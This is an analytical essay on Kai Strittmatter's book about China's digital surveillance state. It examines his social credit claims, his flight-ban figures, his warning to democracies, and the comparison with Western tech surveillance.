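# Kai Strittmatter's warning to Western democracies about surveillance and China

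## Strittmatter, his book and the surveillance state it describes

Kai Strittmatter is a German journalist who reported from China for about fourteen years. His book *Die Neuerfindung der Diktatur* ("The Reinvention of Dictatorship"), published by Piper in October 2018, describes how the Chinese Communist Party uses cameras, phone data and artificial intelligence to renew its rule. The Party stands above the country's state, army and companies. Strittmatter wrote mainly for readers outside China. In the preface he appeals to democracies to take a hard look at themselves, and in the last chapters he follows the Party's influence abroad. The strength of his warning depends first on whether the surveillance state exists in the form he describes.

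### The author and the book

Anna Zwald's *Every Single One of Them Is at the Mercy of the CCP*, a December 2018 interview for Asia Society Switzerland, outlines Strittmatter's career. He was born in the Allgäu in 1965 and studied sinology in Munich, Xi'an and Taipei. He became China correspondent of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a Munich daily, in 1997, moved to Turkey in 2005, returned to Beijing in 2012 and left in October 2018. His next post was in Copenhagen. *Kai Strittmatter*, a profile by the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, lists him as Scandinavia correspondent there.

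Strittmatter's second Beijing posting began in the year Xi Jinping took over the Party, so he saw the change under Xi from the start. The China Project's *Our future tech dystopia begins in China* (2020), a review by a former fellow student, describes the book as, in a sense, a lament for the "Weibo era", the few years before 2013 when Chinese citizens could argue in public on a Twitter-like service.

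Ruth Martin's English translation appeared in 2019 as *We Have Been Harmonised*, and an American edition followed in 2020 with the title's last word spelled "Harmonized". "Harmonised" is Chinese slang for censored or silenced, an ironic reference to the official goal of a "harmonious society".

The first of the book's three parts covers the old tools of dictatorship, including propaganda, terror and the capture of language. The second covers their digital renewal, with a chapter on artificial intelligence and another on how big data and social credit are meant to produce the obedient subject. The third discusses what this means for the world in three chapters: "The Illusion", on how everyone imagines a China of their own, "The World", on how China exerts influence, and "The Future", whose German subtitle refers to all roads leading to Beijing.

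### Control that people carry in their heads

Strittmatter's warning starts with the data available to the Chinese state. In a 2021 interview for the American radio programme *Fresh Air*, published by GPB, he said people can live their whole lives in WeChat, an app on practically every Chinese phone. They use it to chat, pay, apply for credit, identify themselves and even file for divorce. Every payment leaves a record on a server, which he called amazingly convenient for state security. Cameras also monitor the streets. In Shenzhen and Shenyang, he said, a large screen shows a jaywalker's face, name and part of their ID number while they are still in the middle of the road.

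People notice that words disappear from their messages before the recipient sees them. Two of Strittmatter's friends agreed over WeChat to attend a poetry reading in support of the Hong Kong protesters, and the authorities arrested them on the way there.

In 2018 the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, claimed that the national camera network, Skynet, could identify any of China's 1.4 billion citizens within one second. Strittmatter told Zwald that he did not think China had come that far, but his argument does not depend on the claim being true: "it is enough if people believe it to be true." Someone who thinks the state may be watching at any moment will behave as though it always is.

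He takes this idea from two philosophers. In the 18th century, Jeremy Bentham designed the Panopticon, a prison whose inmates can never tell whether the guard in the central tower is watching them. Michel Foucault later used that prison as a model of modern power, and Strittmatter quotes his remark that power, once perfect, should hardly need exercising. The result is internalised control, in which people police themselves because they believe someone may be watching. The official in charge of Shanghai's social credit scheme described a similar policy goal to Strittmatter. She told him that in a few years nobody would mention the system any more, because nobody would have harmful thoughts.

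The argument is good, but the Party still has to catch people. Strittmatter's two friends had made their plans openly on WeChat, so their beliefs about surveillance had not silenced them. It took an arrest to do that, and everyone else learns from arrests like this one. In getAbstract's 2019 interview *We Can No Longer Afford the Naivety When It Comes to China*, Strittmatter acknowledges that terror still stands in the background, and that show trials work because they are arbitrary and can hit anyone. It would be fairer to say that the state can make do with patchy surveillance as long as it punishes some people visibly and nobody can work out where the gaps are.

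Self-censorship is also hard to measure from outside, since a silent citizen may be frightened, persuaded or uninterested. Strittmatter said in 2021 that many Chinese like the cameras because they can leave a handbag on a bus and find it again. Internalised control also has limits. When Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor whom police had reprimanded for warning colleagues about a new virus, died of it in early 2020, Chinese social media filled with open criticism of the government and calls for free speech. The China Project treats the episode as proof that the system had not yet crushed independent thought. The Party soon regained control, partly through censorship and detentions.

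### Points in Rongcheng

Social credit is the part of the book that drew the most attention in the West, especially the pilot scheme in Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province that Strittmatter visited. As he explained on *Fresh Air* in 2021, every citizen there starts with 1,000 points. A score above 1,050 earns the top grade, AAA, while a score below about 600 earns a D, the grade for the officially dishonest. Citizens gain points for giving blood or bone marrow and for tutoring their neighbours' children. One woman got five for lending her basement to a choir that sang revolutionary songs. Citizens lose points for jaywalking, downloading pirated material, leaving dog mess on the lawn and endangering "social harmony" on the internet. The heaviest deductions, he told getAbstract in 2019, are for critical comments about the Party and "illegal religious activities".

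Independent fieldwork on a very similar scheme supports much of this and corrects some of it. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, summarises a 2024 study by the sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas of a city they give the pseudonym "Meritown". The starting score there is also 1,000, and the grades also run from AAA to D. Of the scheme's 389 rules, 124 reward and 265 punish. People with the top grade get a discount on heating bills, while police monitor those with the bottom grade. Seventy-one severe offences lower a person's grade at once. A quarter of these concern political conduct, the largest share of any category, and two thirds of the political offences involve petitioning the local government, which is legal. A person earns 50 points for 300 hours of volunteering and loses the same number for abusing a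 family member.

The scheme is partly political, but two thirds of the offences, and 83% of the severe ones, already broke some law or regulation. It is also less automatic than Strittmatter's 2019 description of it as evaluating citizens "around the clock" suggests. It draws on banks and agencies such as the traffic police, and relies on neighbourhood and village staff to report who sorts their rubbish badly. SCCEI counts such schemes in only 19 of about 330 Chinese cities.

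### What became of the national system

The book's preface predicted that from 2020 a system would record every action of every citizen. No such system exists. The so-called social credit system is a set of blacklists, company ratings and local pilots, and since 2020 it has moved towards business regulation. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* found that its main purpose had become enforcing existing laws. In March 2025 the central authorities issued a new guideline with 23 measures, which China's State Council presented as a step towards a unified national market. Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) notes that the new rules still contain no universal score for every person and company. Giulia Interesse writes in *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses* that the strictest provisions bar seriously dishonest firms from government funds, tax incentives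 and securities offerings. The national scoring standard that Mirko Zumholz describes in *Comprehensive Score* (2025), which took effect in June 2025, applies to companies.

Strittmatter was already hedging in December 2018, two months after the German edition came out, when he told Zwald that social credit was "only one piece in the puzzle" and probably not the decisive one, and that nobody yet knew whether 2020 would bring one system or several. That judgement has proved far more accurate than the preface. It also means that the failure of the 2020 prediction damages the book less than it might seem to, because his main argument is about phones, cameras and fear, and doesn't depend on the points schemes.

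The question could reopen if China adds artificial intelligence to its social credit system. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) reports a study by a Chinese legal scholar, who thinks this would help the government monitor and assess citizens and risks creating large-scale surveillance. Strittmatter's book announced such surveillance eight years earlier, but the scholar treats it as a possibility.

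### Counting the flight bans

One sanction that does operate nationwide bars people on the courts' blacklist from buying plane or high-speed rail tickets. Strittmatter told getAbstract in 2019 that the ban had blocked more than 20 million purchases of international plane tickets in 2018. On *Fresh Air* in 2021, he said that more than 17 million people had been banned from flying in 2018.

The second figure comes from the 2018 annual report of China's National Public Credit Information Centre and counts blocked purchases. WHYY's *China bars millions from travel for ‘social credit’ offenses*, an Associated Press story, reports that the system blocked would-be travellers 17.5 million times, so a debtor who tried five times would be counted five times. Headlines such as the South China Morning Post's *China’s social credit system shows its teeth, banning millions from taking flights* made it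 easy to mistake purchases for people. The first figure matches the 20.47 million refused plane tickets that the state planning agency announced in 2019, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s credit system stops the sale of over 26 million plane*. The same article puts the number of people classed as untrustworthy by the end of March 2019 at 13.49 million, too few for each of the 17.5 million blocked purchases to have involved a different person.

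Both of Strittmatter's figures, 17.5 million and 20.47 million, are most likely running totals of refused tickets since the list opened in October 2013, rather than totals for a single year. Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist nearly 9.6 mln defaulters* (2018) reported that the courts had stopped 9.36 million plane ticket purchases by the end of 2017. China Daily's *Blacklist forces 2.5m to comply with court orders* (2018) gives 11.22 million by May 2018. Together with Strittmatter's figures, these form one rising series. If 17.5 million refusals had fallen within 2018, as the Associated Press wrote, the total by spring 2019 would have been nearly 27 million rather than 20.47 million.

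In both interviews, he also presents the ban as the result of a low score, but courts blacklist people for defying their orders, mostly over debts. This makes the blacklist more ordinary than he suggests, though not harmless. Human Rights Watch's *China's Chilling 'Social Credit' Blacklist* (2017) describes a lawyer, Li Xiaolin, who could not buy a plane ticket because a court had found his apology "insincere".

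### How well the machinery works

ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) is the best early test of the wider picture. In it, Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg analysed about 76,000 government procurement notices from 2004 to May 2020. According to ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*, the number of notices grew by nearly 1,900% between 2010 and 2019, and in 2019 authorities in a third of all Chinese counties bought surveillance equipment. But offices did not share data well, technologies did not fit together, and no single database held everything. Batke and Ohlberg conclude that China had no "perfect panopticon", but that the system need not work perfectly to be an effective means of control. Strittmatter makes the same point about the 1.4 billion faces. Procurement notices are limited evidence because they record what officials wanted, not what the equipment did after it was installed.

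The political scientist Minxin Pei thinks cameras are only part of how China watches its people. In an interview with Mercy Kuo about his 2024 book, *The Sentinel State*, he describes "distributed surveillance", which spreads the work across police, state companies, universities, neighbourhood committees and a large number of informants. Party committees at every level coordinate them. Pei estimates that the domestic security service has about 100,000 agents, whereas a force on the scale of East Germany's Stasi would need 8.4 million. Strittmatter said in 2021 that once people believe in the all-seeing eye, "you don't even need the policemen at the corner anymore". In Pei's account, many others do that policeman's job, including employers and neighbourhood committees. The two views are compatible, but Pei attributes much more of the system's effectiveness to the Party's organisation and less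 to its technology.

Pressure also varies greatly by place and person. Didi Kirsten Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, report on a study of 346,298 procurement records from Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong by the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), an American research group. The records include references to "11 types and 59 kinds of key persons" and to an alarm for identifying people who are not Han Chinese. A subsidiary of the French company Thales received more than $10 million for fingerprint and palm-print systems for the Hong Kong police. C4ADS found its documents by searching for the security apparatus's own vocabulary in regions the Party regards as threats, so they cannot show what life is like for an office worker in Hangzhou. ChinaFile had found the same schemes inside and outside Xinjiang, but in Xinjiang the authorities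 watch whole ethnic and religious groups. Human Rights Watch, which reverse-engineered a police app used there, likewise judged its basic design similar to systems that police were planning across China.

Since then the authorities have been working to close the gaps that ChinaFile described. OODA Loop's *China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* summarises a Financial Times analysis of more than a dozen procurement documents, which found local governments installing AI systems meant to predict unrest. Annahar's *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* cites a $200,000 contract from 2025 for a "Holistic Personnel Archive System" in one Shanghai district, and describes automation replacing slow, error-prone manual work. HRIC (2026), a report by Human Rights in China, says that the firm Geedge Networks is developing tools that combine internet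 activity, location and telephone records to estimate a person's "political risk" before that person has done anything in public. Most of these systems are still being bought or developed, and nobody outside has shown how accurate their predictions are. The newest step is a set of legal rules for a national digital identity. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China* (2026), published on 4 December, warns that these rules will probably erode what remains of online anonymity. A shared identity could also make it easier to link the separate databases that ChinaFile found in 2020.

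## Why he says China should make democracies examine themselves

Strittmatter had the idea for the book on the day Donald Trump won the American presidency in November 2016. According to The China Project, he feared that Trump would weaken the international community's credibility and its willingness to resist Beijing. He had worked in both Turkey and China, and the way Trump and other Western populists spoke also reminded him of how authoritarian systems manipulate language and minds. He wanted to warn democracies about "the shameless lie as an instrument of control".

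### The argument in the preface

Strittmatter wrote the preface as an appeal and did not lay it out as a formal argument, but its steps are easy to set out:

1. Freedom from despotism is a rare exception in history.
2. Western citizens have had it for so long that they take it for granted.
3. The autocrat's methods are already at work in their own countries.
4. People who saw those methods full-grown in China would recognise them at home and wake up.

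Conclusion: democracies should look hard at China in order to examine themselves. "Mirror argument" is a convenient name for this.

In the preface Strittmatter imagines a compulsory year abroad that would show Europeans life without the freedoms they have stopped noticing. He warns that it is not enough to have a vague sense that things will be fine. John Lanchester, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books in October 2019, recalls an earlier example of this optimism, Bill Clinton's joke in 2000 that controlling the internet would be like nailing jello to the wall. In his 2021 *Fresh Air* interview, published by GPB, Strittmatter complained about the "tech prophets" who had promised for decades that every new technology would undermine authoritarian rule.

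The first premise is well supported. V-Dem, a Swedish project that measures democracy through annual expert surveys, finds that about three quarters of the world's population live under authoritarian rule and that liberal democracy has become the rarest type of regime. The political scientist Johannes Gerschewski cites these findings in APuZ (2026), an issue on authoritarianism from the journal of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education.

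Strittmatter's argument depends most on its fourth premise, for which he has the least evidence. People who look at China may not see a warning. Deutschlandfunk's *Warum hat China weltweit immer mehr Fans?* (30 November 2026) reports that China is growing more popular around the world because people associate it with robotaxis, AI and electric cars. In *Chinas neue Macht* (2020), a short book of 33 questions and answers, Strittmatter himself describes admirers who compare Beijing's giant new airport, finished in record time, with Berlin's airport fiasco and conclude that autocracy has found a magic formula. A European who spent the compulsory year in Shanghai might well come home impressed by the trains. The visitor would probably see the warning only after getting to know people the state had punished, as correspondents do, and most exchange students never meet such people.

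### The deer and the horse

Strittmatter uses an old Chinese story to explain what an autocrat's lies are for. In 207 BC Zhao Gao, chancellor of the Qin dynasty, was preparing to seize power. He presented a deer to the young emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials what they saw. Some kept quiet, some agreed that it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later punished those who had called it a deer.

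Zhao Gao was testing the officials with an absurd lie that he did not expect anyone to believe. An official who repeated a plausible falsehood might have been mistaken, but one who called a deer a horse showed that he would obey. Anyone who had thought of resisting also learned how few colleagues would stand with him, and everyone who had said "horse" now had a reason to keep the lie going. Strittmatter concludes that autocrats lie mainly to subdue people rather than to convince them.

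This is persuasive about officials, but his own reporting suggests that it is incomplete. "Propaganda works, censorship works," he said in 2021, because people who have no other information believe much of what they hear. A young Beijing teacher told him that his "incredibly tech-savvy" students got round the censors only to follow celebrities. When they came across foreign accounts of Chinese history, "they look at me helplessly". Those students differ from the officials at court, who knew they were looking at a deer.

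The same is true of Trump. An aide who repeats an obvious untruth shows loyalty, but many of Trump's voters sincerely believed that he had won the 2020 election. An American official who tells the truth usually risks their job rather than their life, and can repeat it on television the next day. The story of the deer explains the method well, but it is much less useful for judging how far a president can take it while courts, newspapers and rival parties still function.

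Strittmatter developed the comparison in *Chinas neue Macht*. His favourite scene in Chinese cinema is from Jia Zhangke's *Still Life*. A building in the background fires rocket engines and takes off, and none of the characters looks round. He long thought the feeling that anything might happen was peculiar to China and other autocracies. Since Trump's rise, he writes, the surreal has been nearly everywhere. He advises readers to think of the Chinese, who he says spend their whole lives in such a hall of mirrors.

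Europeans can learn from China's example only if the Chinese are not fundamentally different from them, and Strittmatter says they are not. "We are all more alike than many believe", he writes in the same book. He sees the Party's claim that China cannot be understood through Western logic as a trap, and points out that Xi Jinping preaches an ideology invented largely by a German, Karl Marx.

### A mirror and a rival

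In the introduction to *Chinas neue Macht*, Strittmatter writes that whoever speaks about China today is always speaking about us as well, because China has moved into our midst and is preparing to help decide our future. That reason is about Chinese power, although the statement sounds like the mirror argument, that China shows where Western tendencies could end. He often combines that argument with the claim that China is a rival that profits when democracies are weak.

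The claim that China is a preview of the West's future needs different evidence from the claim that it is a rival who gains from Western weakness. To support the first, one would have to find similar steps in Western countries and some reason to think those steps lead towards a Chinese outcome, whether or not Beijing takes any interest in the West. The second depends on what Beijing wants, what it does abroad and what it gets out of it, all of which could be shown even if every Western democracy were healthy.

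The evidence of Beijing's intentions is strong. Lanchester discusses Document Number Nine, a leaked Party paper from 2013 that lists constitutional democracy, universal values, civil society and independent journalism among the dangers to fight. But the paper is about control inside China, so it shows hostility to these ideas more than a plan to defeat them elsewhere. As evidence of influence abroad, Strittmatter points to Beijing's spending in eastern and southern Europe. He writes that with Hungary and Greece, China is "practically sitting round the table in Brussels". He told getAbstract in 2019 that democracies were gradually giving up their own successful model because of economic dependence. Valentin Weber's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, a report for the National Endowment for Democracy, examines four data technologies that could strengthen China's model of rule and spread repression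 beyond its borders.

Beijing also makes direct use of Western failures. In January 2026 a commentary in the state-owned China Daily (2026) argued against democracy itself by citing the 19 consecutive years of democratic decline reported by the American organisation Freedom House, and then by pointing to Trump. The commentary doesn't show that anyone outside China was persuaded. APuZ's *Liberale Weltordnung* (2025) describes authoritarian states joining forces to reshape the world order while Trump withdrew the United States from multilateral institutions.

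Wolf (2026), in *Die Krise in China ist tief. Und dies auch schon seit langem*, an interview with the sinologist Susanne Weigelin-Schwiedrzik, calls China's economic model more fragile than it looks. This makes China seem less like an unstoppable competitor, but it doesn't weaken Strittmatter's argument that China should make democracies examine themselves, since a struggling dictatorship can show people what dictatorship is like just as well as a thriving one.

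The two claims can even lead to opposite judgments of the same government, which might take a hard line against China and copy its methods at home. A reader who took from Strittmatter only that China is dangerous could support such a government without misgivings. HKS Student Policy Review's *The Next Phase of the U.S.-China Cold War Is About Power*, written nine months into Trump's second term, describes the president as adopting some of China's authoritarian methods while the rivalry continues. It also mentions that some people in China speak of an American "Cultural Revolution".

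### From the pandemic to "our fatalism"

Strittmatter added the pandemic to the 2020 edition as an example of both claims. After the anger over Li Wenliang's death, some observers outside China expected a "Chernobyl moment" that would shake the regime. Instead, the Party declared "total victory" over the virus and honoured the doctor as a martyr. Strittmatter blames Trump as well as the censors for the Party's recovery. He writes that Trump's handling of the virus made him the best partner the Party could have wished for in making people forget its sins.

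China's restrictions brought the virus under control fairly quickly in 2020. This fits a finding by Lars Lott and Aurel Croissant, also in APuZ, that autocracies do well at tasks that require centralised decisions, strict enforcement and a short time horizon, although they perform worse than democracies overall. In his introduction to *Chinas neue Macht*, Strittmatter stresses that officials in Wuhan had earlier reflexively covered up the outbreak and helped it to spread. The Party's success story had become less convincing by late 2022, when protests against lockdowns broke out in several Chinese cities and the government abandoned its zero-Covid policy within weeks.

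By the time of his 2021 *Fresh Air* interview, Strittmatter had shifted his emphasis towards democracies' need to examine themselves. He said people sometimes asked him whether they needed to fear China, and he answered no: "What we need to fear — if we need to fear anything — is actually ourselves." He named fatalism and resignation as the dangers and called on people to fight for their own values and system. This differs slightly from the preface's concern with complacency, since a fatalist may expect the worst but think nothing can be done about it. A frightening book about China might cure complacency but make fatalism worse. All these statements date from 2018 to 2021, and it is unclear whether Strittmatter would put things the same way after Trump's return to office.

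### What the reviewers made of it

Most of the reviews were warm. The technology writer John Naughton called the book the "most accessible and best informed account" so far of China's move from networked authoritarianism to networked totalitarianism in the opening of his Observer review (Memex, *Networked totalitarianism*). By his definition, an authoritarian regime has relatively limited aims, while a totalitarian one seeks extremely tight control over both public and private life.

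Lanchester wrote that the danger for the West is that it will build by accident and negligence the apparatus that the Party is building on purpose. He had spent a week in 2013 reading the documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and was struck that democracies had never collectively decided to give their secret services so much access. New technology made the data available, and the services took it. He drew the most practical lesson from the mirror argument, which was that democracies should begin with a complete ban on real-time facial recognition. His case doesn't depend on Western leaders wanting to be dictators.

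Thorben Pelzer was more critical in his review of the 2020 German edition for the journal *Comparativ*, though he recommended the book to both China specialists and general readers. He praised its evidence and its treatment of persecuted lawyers and writers as individuals. But he thought Strittmatter went too far in reviving the theory of totalitarianism and in applying Nazi-era words such as "Gleichschaltung" and "Blitzkrieg" to China. He also objected to passages that present Xi's rule as foreshadowed in Chinese tradition, an awkward criticism for Strittmatter, who firmly rejects cultural explanations in *Chinas neue Macht*.

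The dispute over whether China is "totalitarian" affects how much democracies can learn about themselves from it, because a more extreme China is more frightening but less like anything in Europe or America. In Keen's pandemic-era podcast *Kai Strittmatter on Life in China's Surveillance State*, Strittmatter said that the term was nonsense for China after Mao, when the state stopped trying to get into every last corner of people's brains, but that it now fits again. Gerschewski classes China as a one-party authoritarian regime and thinks that at most North Korea still counts as totalitarian, with some reservations.

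### The charge of feeding a new cold war

Strittmatter's book belongs to a wave of worried German writing about China. In a review essay on such books, the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP, 2019) found that scepticism or even fear had replaced the old Western self-assurance. Critics worry that this mood feeds a new cold war. Table.Media's interview with Grégoire Roos has their complaint as its headline, *We turn normal challenges into fundamental threats* (2024). In *It's a classic defense reflex to drag unpleasant revelations through the mud* (Peltsch, 2024), the journalist Markus Frenzel answers a harsher accusation, that his book on Chinese influence in Germany fanned hatred of Chinese people.

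Strittmatter has a good defence against that accusation. He told Zwald in 2018 that he had "boundless admiration for the Chinese people" and only wished they could live with more dignity. His 2021 answer about fear also points away from confrontation, and Lanchester's review shows that a reader can finish the book wanting to reform British policing. The accusation is more convincing when applied to his language. He calls China the greatest challenge to liberal democracy, and Pelzer notes that he explicitly considers a military escalation possible. Such statements may be accurate, but readers will remember a word like "Blitzkrieg" longer than an appeal to examine themselves.

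The Heidelberg sinologist Marina Rudyak proposes "strategic empathy" as an alternative. In *Book excerpt*, Rudyak (2025) writes that China has studied the West through a telescope for 150 years, while the West has often looked through the same telescope backwards. "China knows us far better than we know it", she writes, and she wants to reduce this gap. Her approach doesn't require trusting the Party, but she says in Table.Media's *Marina Rudyak* (2023) that anyone who wants to understand China's strategies under Xi has to read what the Party says and take it seriously.

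Strittmatter would agree with that, since he spent years reading Party documents and talking to officials. He and Rudyak disagree about what the knowledge is for. Rudyak wants Europeans to understand how China sees its own interests so that they can deal with it better. Strittmatter, in his mirror argument, asks them to look at China and think about Europe, and someone who does only that can easily stop noticing whatever in China has no European counterpart. His reporting is much richer than this, but his appeal in the preface does encourage such a narrow view.

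### Whether China is the right place to look

Democracies also decay for internal reasons, which the example of China may do little to explain. Gerschewski says the United States since Trump's return has followed a script familiar from other countries, in which leaders undermine the courts, shake trust in elections, harass universities and law firms, and weaken critical media. His examples are Turkey under Erdoğan, Hungary under Orbán, Serbia under Vučić, Poland under Kaczyński, the Philippines under Duterte and India under Modi. All these leaders came to power through elections, while the Chinese Communist Party won a civil war and has never had a competitive system to dismantle. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, whose essay Blätter's *Kurzgefasst* (2025) summarises, likewise argue that the United States faces "competitive authoritarianism" rather than dictatorship.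 In such a system, the opposition remains legal but the government uses the state against it.

Strittmatter's best reply would probably be to point to Turkey, which he knew at first hand. In 2018 he compared Xi with Erdoğan and guessed that both had made so many enemies that they feared for themselves and their families if they ever left office. Turkey would be a better warning for Americans and Europeans than China, because it shows an elected leader taking a democracy apart. China better shows what happens later, both in how people talk once criticism has become dangerous and in what a state can do with phones and cameras when no court will stop it. Strittmatter located the danger in Western resignation, so the objection counts against his choice of example but leaves his diagnosis mostly intact.

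The evidence for his third premise is stronger now than it was in 2018. V-Dem finds that the world's level of democracy in 2025 was back to where it had been in 1978, with substantial decline under way in 44 countries. The United States scored 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1 in 2023 and has since lost 0.22 points, a drop unprecedented in its history. APuZ's *MAGA* (2025) describes the country as leaving the circle of liberal democracies and leaves open whether this can be reversed.

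Complacency is harder to establish, because V-Dem's experts rate institutions, and a country's score would fall in the same way whether its citizens had paid no attention to what was happening, approved of it, or fought it and lost. The editor of the 2026 issue says that people in Brazil, South Korea and Poland successfully resisted attempts at an autocratic takeover. Even Hungary, which researchers still class as an electoral autocracy, shows signs of moving towards democracy again now that Orbán is out of office. Felix Wiebrecht adds in the same issue that many such declines can be reversed, but that the restored democracies often stay fragile.

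Brazil, South Korea and Poland all emerged from dictatorship in the 1980s. Many of their citizens therefore already had the experience that Strittmatter's compulsory year abroad is meant to provide, which might explain why they resisted. But Hungary, Serbia and the Philippines also had dictatorships within living memory, and voters there still elected leaders who weakened democracy, as voters in Poland had done before they changed course. Living under a dictatorship may help people to fight back, but it has not reliably stopped them from electing such leaders.

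## Western technology companies and the line he draws between them and Beijing

In 2019 Strittmatter told getAbstract that managers of the big American technology firms envy the seemingly unlimited opportunities that AI companies have in China. When they read the horror stories about Chinese surveillance, he said, "suddenly these are no longer horror stories, but business models." He sees the rule of law as the difference between the West and China, because it makes some business models illegal and firms that break the rules face sanctions.

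In the same interview he rejected the idea that American and Chinese surveillance differ only in degree. He said it regularly stunned him to hear people call them "the same thing anyway", since the United States has an opposition, critical journalism and an independent judiciary. He thought it was no coincidence that America, not China, had produced a whistleblower like Edward Snowden.

Citizens therefore have to rely on the law, and on somebody willing to enforce it, rather than on companies to restrain themselves. This can be tested by checking whether a court, a newspaper or a parliament finds out when surveillance in a democracy goes too far and stops it.

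Strittmatter's interviews, and the reviews and published extracts of his book, contain very little about the data that Google, Facebook and Amazon hold. The China Project, for instance, describes him as criticizing the international community for its slow response to Beijing's influence. His case about Western companies therefore rests mainly on a few sentences from 2019, and most of the work on the subject is by other writers.

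### How good the evidence of envy is

Strittmatter gathered his material on the Chinese side. He told Zwald in 2018 that many people were returning to China from Silicon Valley because they could earn more there and faced barely any privacy rules. One of them told him "with shining eyes" that China was the Wild West. This shows why engineers liked working in China, but he didn't name any American managers who envied them.

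PBS's *How US Tech Created China's Police State* offers better evidence that companies will not restrain themselves. It describes marketing documents in which American firms pitched equipment to the Chinese police until quite recently, despite repeated warnings about how the police were using it. One Dell post advertised "all race recognition" on a laptop. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft are a partial counterexample, since all three paused or ended the development of facial recognition for police forces. But those decisions were voluntary, so the companies can reverse them, and according to Asia Society, they made them under pressure from civil rights advocates and a wave of antiracist activism.

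Strittmatter's Wild West remark is now dated. China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021, and in 2022 regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion over its handling of data. Chinese firms now face real privacy rules, although no Chinese court will enforce them against the Party. A privacy law is therefore not enough to distinguish the two systems. It matters more whether anyone independent can use the law against the state, and Strittmatter describes this difference better with his list of opposition, press and judges than with his remark about illegal business models.

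### Convenience and safety

In the 2021 interview published by GPB, Strittmatter said the Chinese government gives people two reasons to accept surveillance, convenience and safety. Even street beggars take payment by phone, he said, and will tell you how convenient it is. The journalists Josh Chin and Liza Lin came to a similar view in their book. In The China Project's *The age of state surveillance*, one of them says the Chinese state has a terrifying stick but also offers "a pretty appealing carrot", a simpler and more predictable life, and uses a lot of American technology to provide it.

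Western customers hear the argument from convenience all the time. In *China's Present, America's Future*, a columnist for The American Conservative who had been reading Strittmatter's book applied this argument to smart speakers. He wrote that Americans would scream if the government put a listening device in their living room, yet they willingly order one from Amazon. He thought only political and cultural resistance kept the United States from using the technology as China does, though Strittmatter would presumably add the courts.

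Western governments also cite safety to justify surveillance. In *Authoritarian Surveillance*, the criminologist Volinz (2025) observes that democracies sometimes celebrate intrusive tools as legitimate ways to defend democracy. Chinese and Western governments therefore give much the same reasons, but their citizens differ in how they can act on their doubts. Strittmatter noted in 2021 that China has no tradition of public debate on privacy or data protection. A Londoner who dislikes police cameras can join a campaign against them and take the police to court.

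Public debate helps only if people know what is being collected, though, and the history of Google suggests that for years they did not.

### Surveillance capitalism

The scholar Shoshana Zuboff uses the term "surveillance capitalism" for business models that collect personal data to predict and influence behaviour. In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, she traces them to Google. The company first treated records of people's searches as waste, then used them to improve its search engine. After the dot-com crash of 2001, with investors pressing for revenue, Google began using the records to match advertisements to users.

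Zuboff calls the data left over after improving the service "behavioural surplus". In her account, advertisers are the real customers and users supply the raw material. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. More data improves predictions, so companies then had a reason to collect it in homes and cars as well. An Amazon executive spoke of making the voice assistant Alexa "as pervasive as we possibly can".

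Secrecy was part of the model. Zuboff cites a former Google executive's recollection that co-founder Larry Page opposed anything that might "stir the privacy pot". If she is right, many users never made the trade of privacy for convenience that the columnist describes, because nobody had told them what they were giving up.

Google differs from a Chinese ministry because its advertisers want sales and it cannot arrest anyone for a search. Schweizer Monat similarly argues that data harvesting by Meta, Google and Amazon is worrying, but that the fundamental difference from Chinese companies is who stands behind them. Zuboff and Strittmatter even agree on the remedy, since she insists that humans created surveillance capitalism and democracies can restrain or outlaw it.

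Strittmatter and Zuboff disagree about whether the law is restraining Western technology companies. Strittmatter spoke in 2019 as though it already was. Zuboff's *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy* (2022) calls their power "what happened when US democracy stood down". Her view is more accurate for the United States, which had no general federal privacy law in 2019. American companies had built most of what she describes without needing to break a privacy law.

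The companies' owners may also help decide what the law is. In APuZ's *Autoritarismus* (2026), Seraphine Maerz argues that the building blocks already exist for a "tech autocracy", in which technology billionaires control the economic, infrastructural and communicative foundations. Kronauer (2025), in *Ist dies schon Wahnsinn, so hat es doch Methode*, sees those billionaires and Trump's MAGA movement as the two forces behind an attack on American institutions and the rule of law. Strittmatter pictured companies that want more than the law allows, but he did not discuss what happens if their owners join a government that is weakening the law.

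### "The same thing anyway"

People still make the claim that stunned Strittmatter. Fernández-Galiano (2025) writes in *Digital Autocracies* that "the two superpowers are already digital autocracies." *Through a glass, darkly* (2018), an article in the *International Journal of Communication*, makes a more careful case. It classes data-based surveillance as an authoritarian practice in its own right, one that Western states and industry carry on together without accountability. Governments write it into law, and popular culture makes it seem normal.

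Volinz goes further and says the boundary between democratic and authoritarian surveillance is "blurrier than ever". State surveillance is merging with surveillance by companies that already hold much of our personal data, and AI is removing an old limit on surveillance, which was that there were too few people to read everything. The articles he introduces include one by Jiménez and Farias on how the Spanish state watched Catalan, Basque and left-wing members of parliament.

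These scholars classify practices, whereas Strittmatter compared whole political systems, so both can be right. A Spanish politician targeted by police infiltrators may suffer much the same intrusion as a Chinese lawyer, but the politician can still sue and stand for re-election, and academics can publish research on the case.

But the 2018 article raises a difficulty that Strittmatter does not address in his remarks. If a parliament has authorised the surveillance, a court that applies the law faithfully will permit it, so the rule of law protects privacy only where the law itself does. Britain responded to Snowden's disclosures partly by passing the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, which put bulk data collection on a clearer legal footing.

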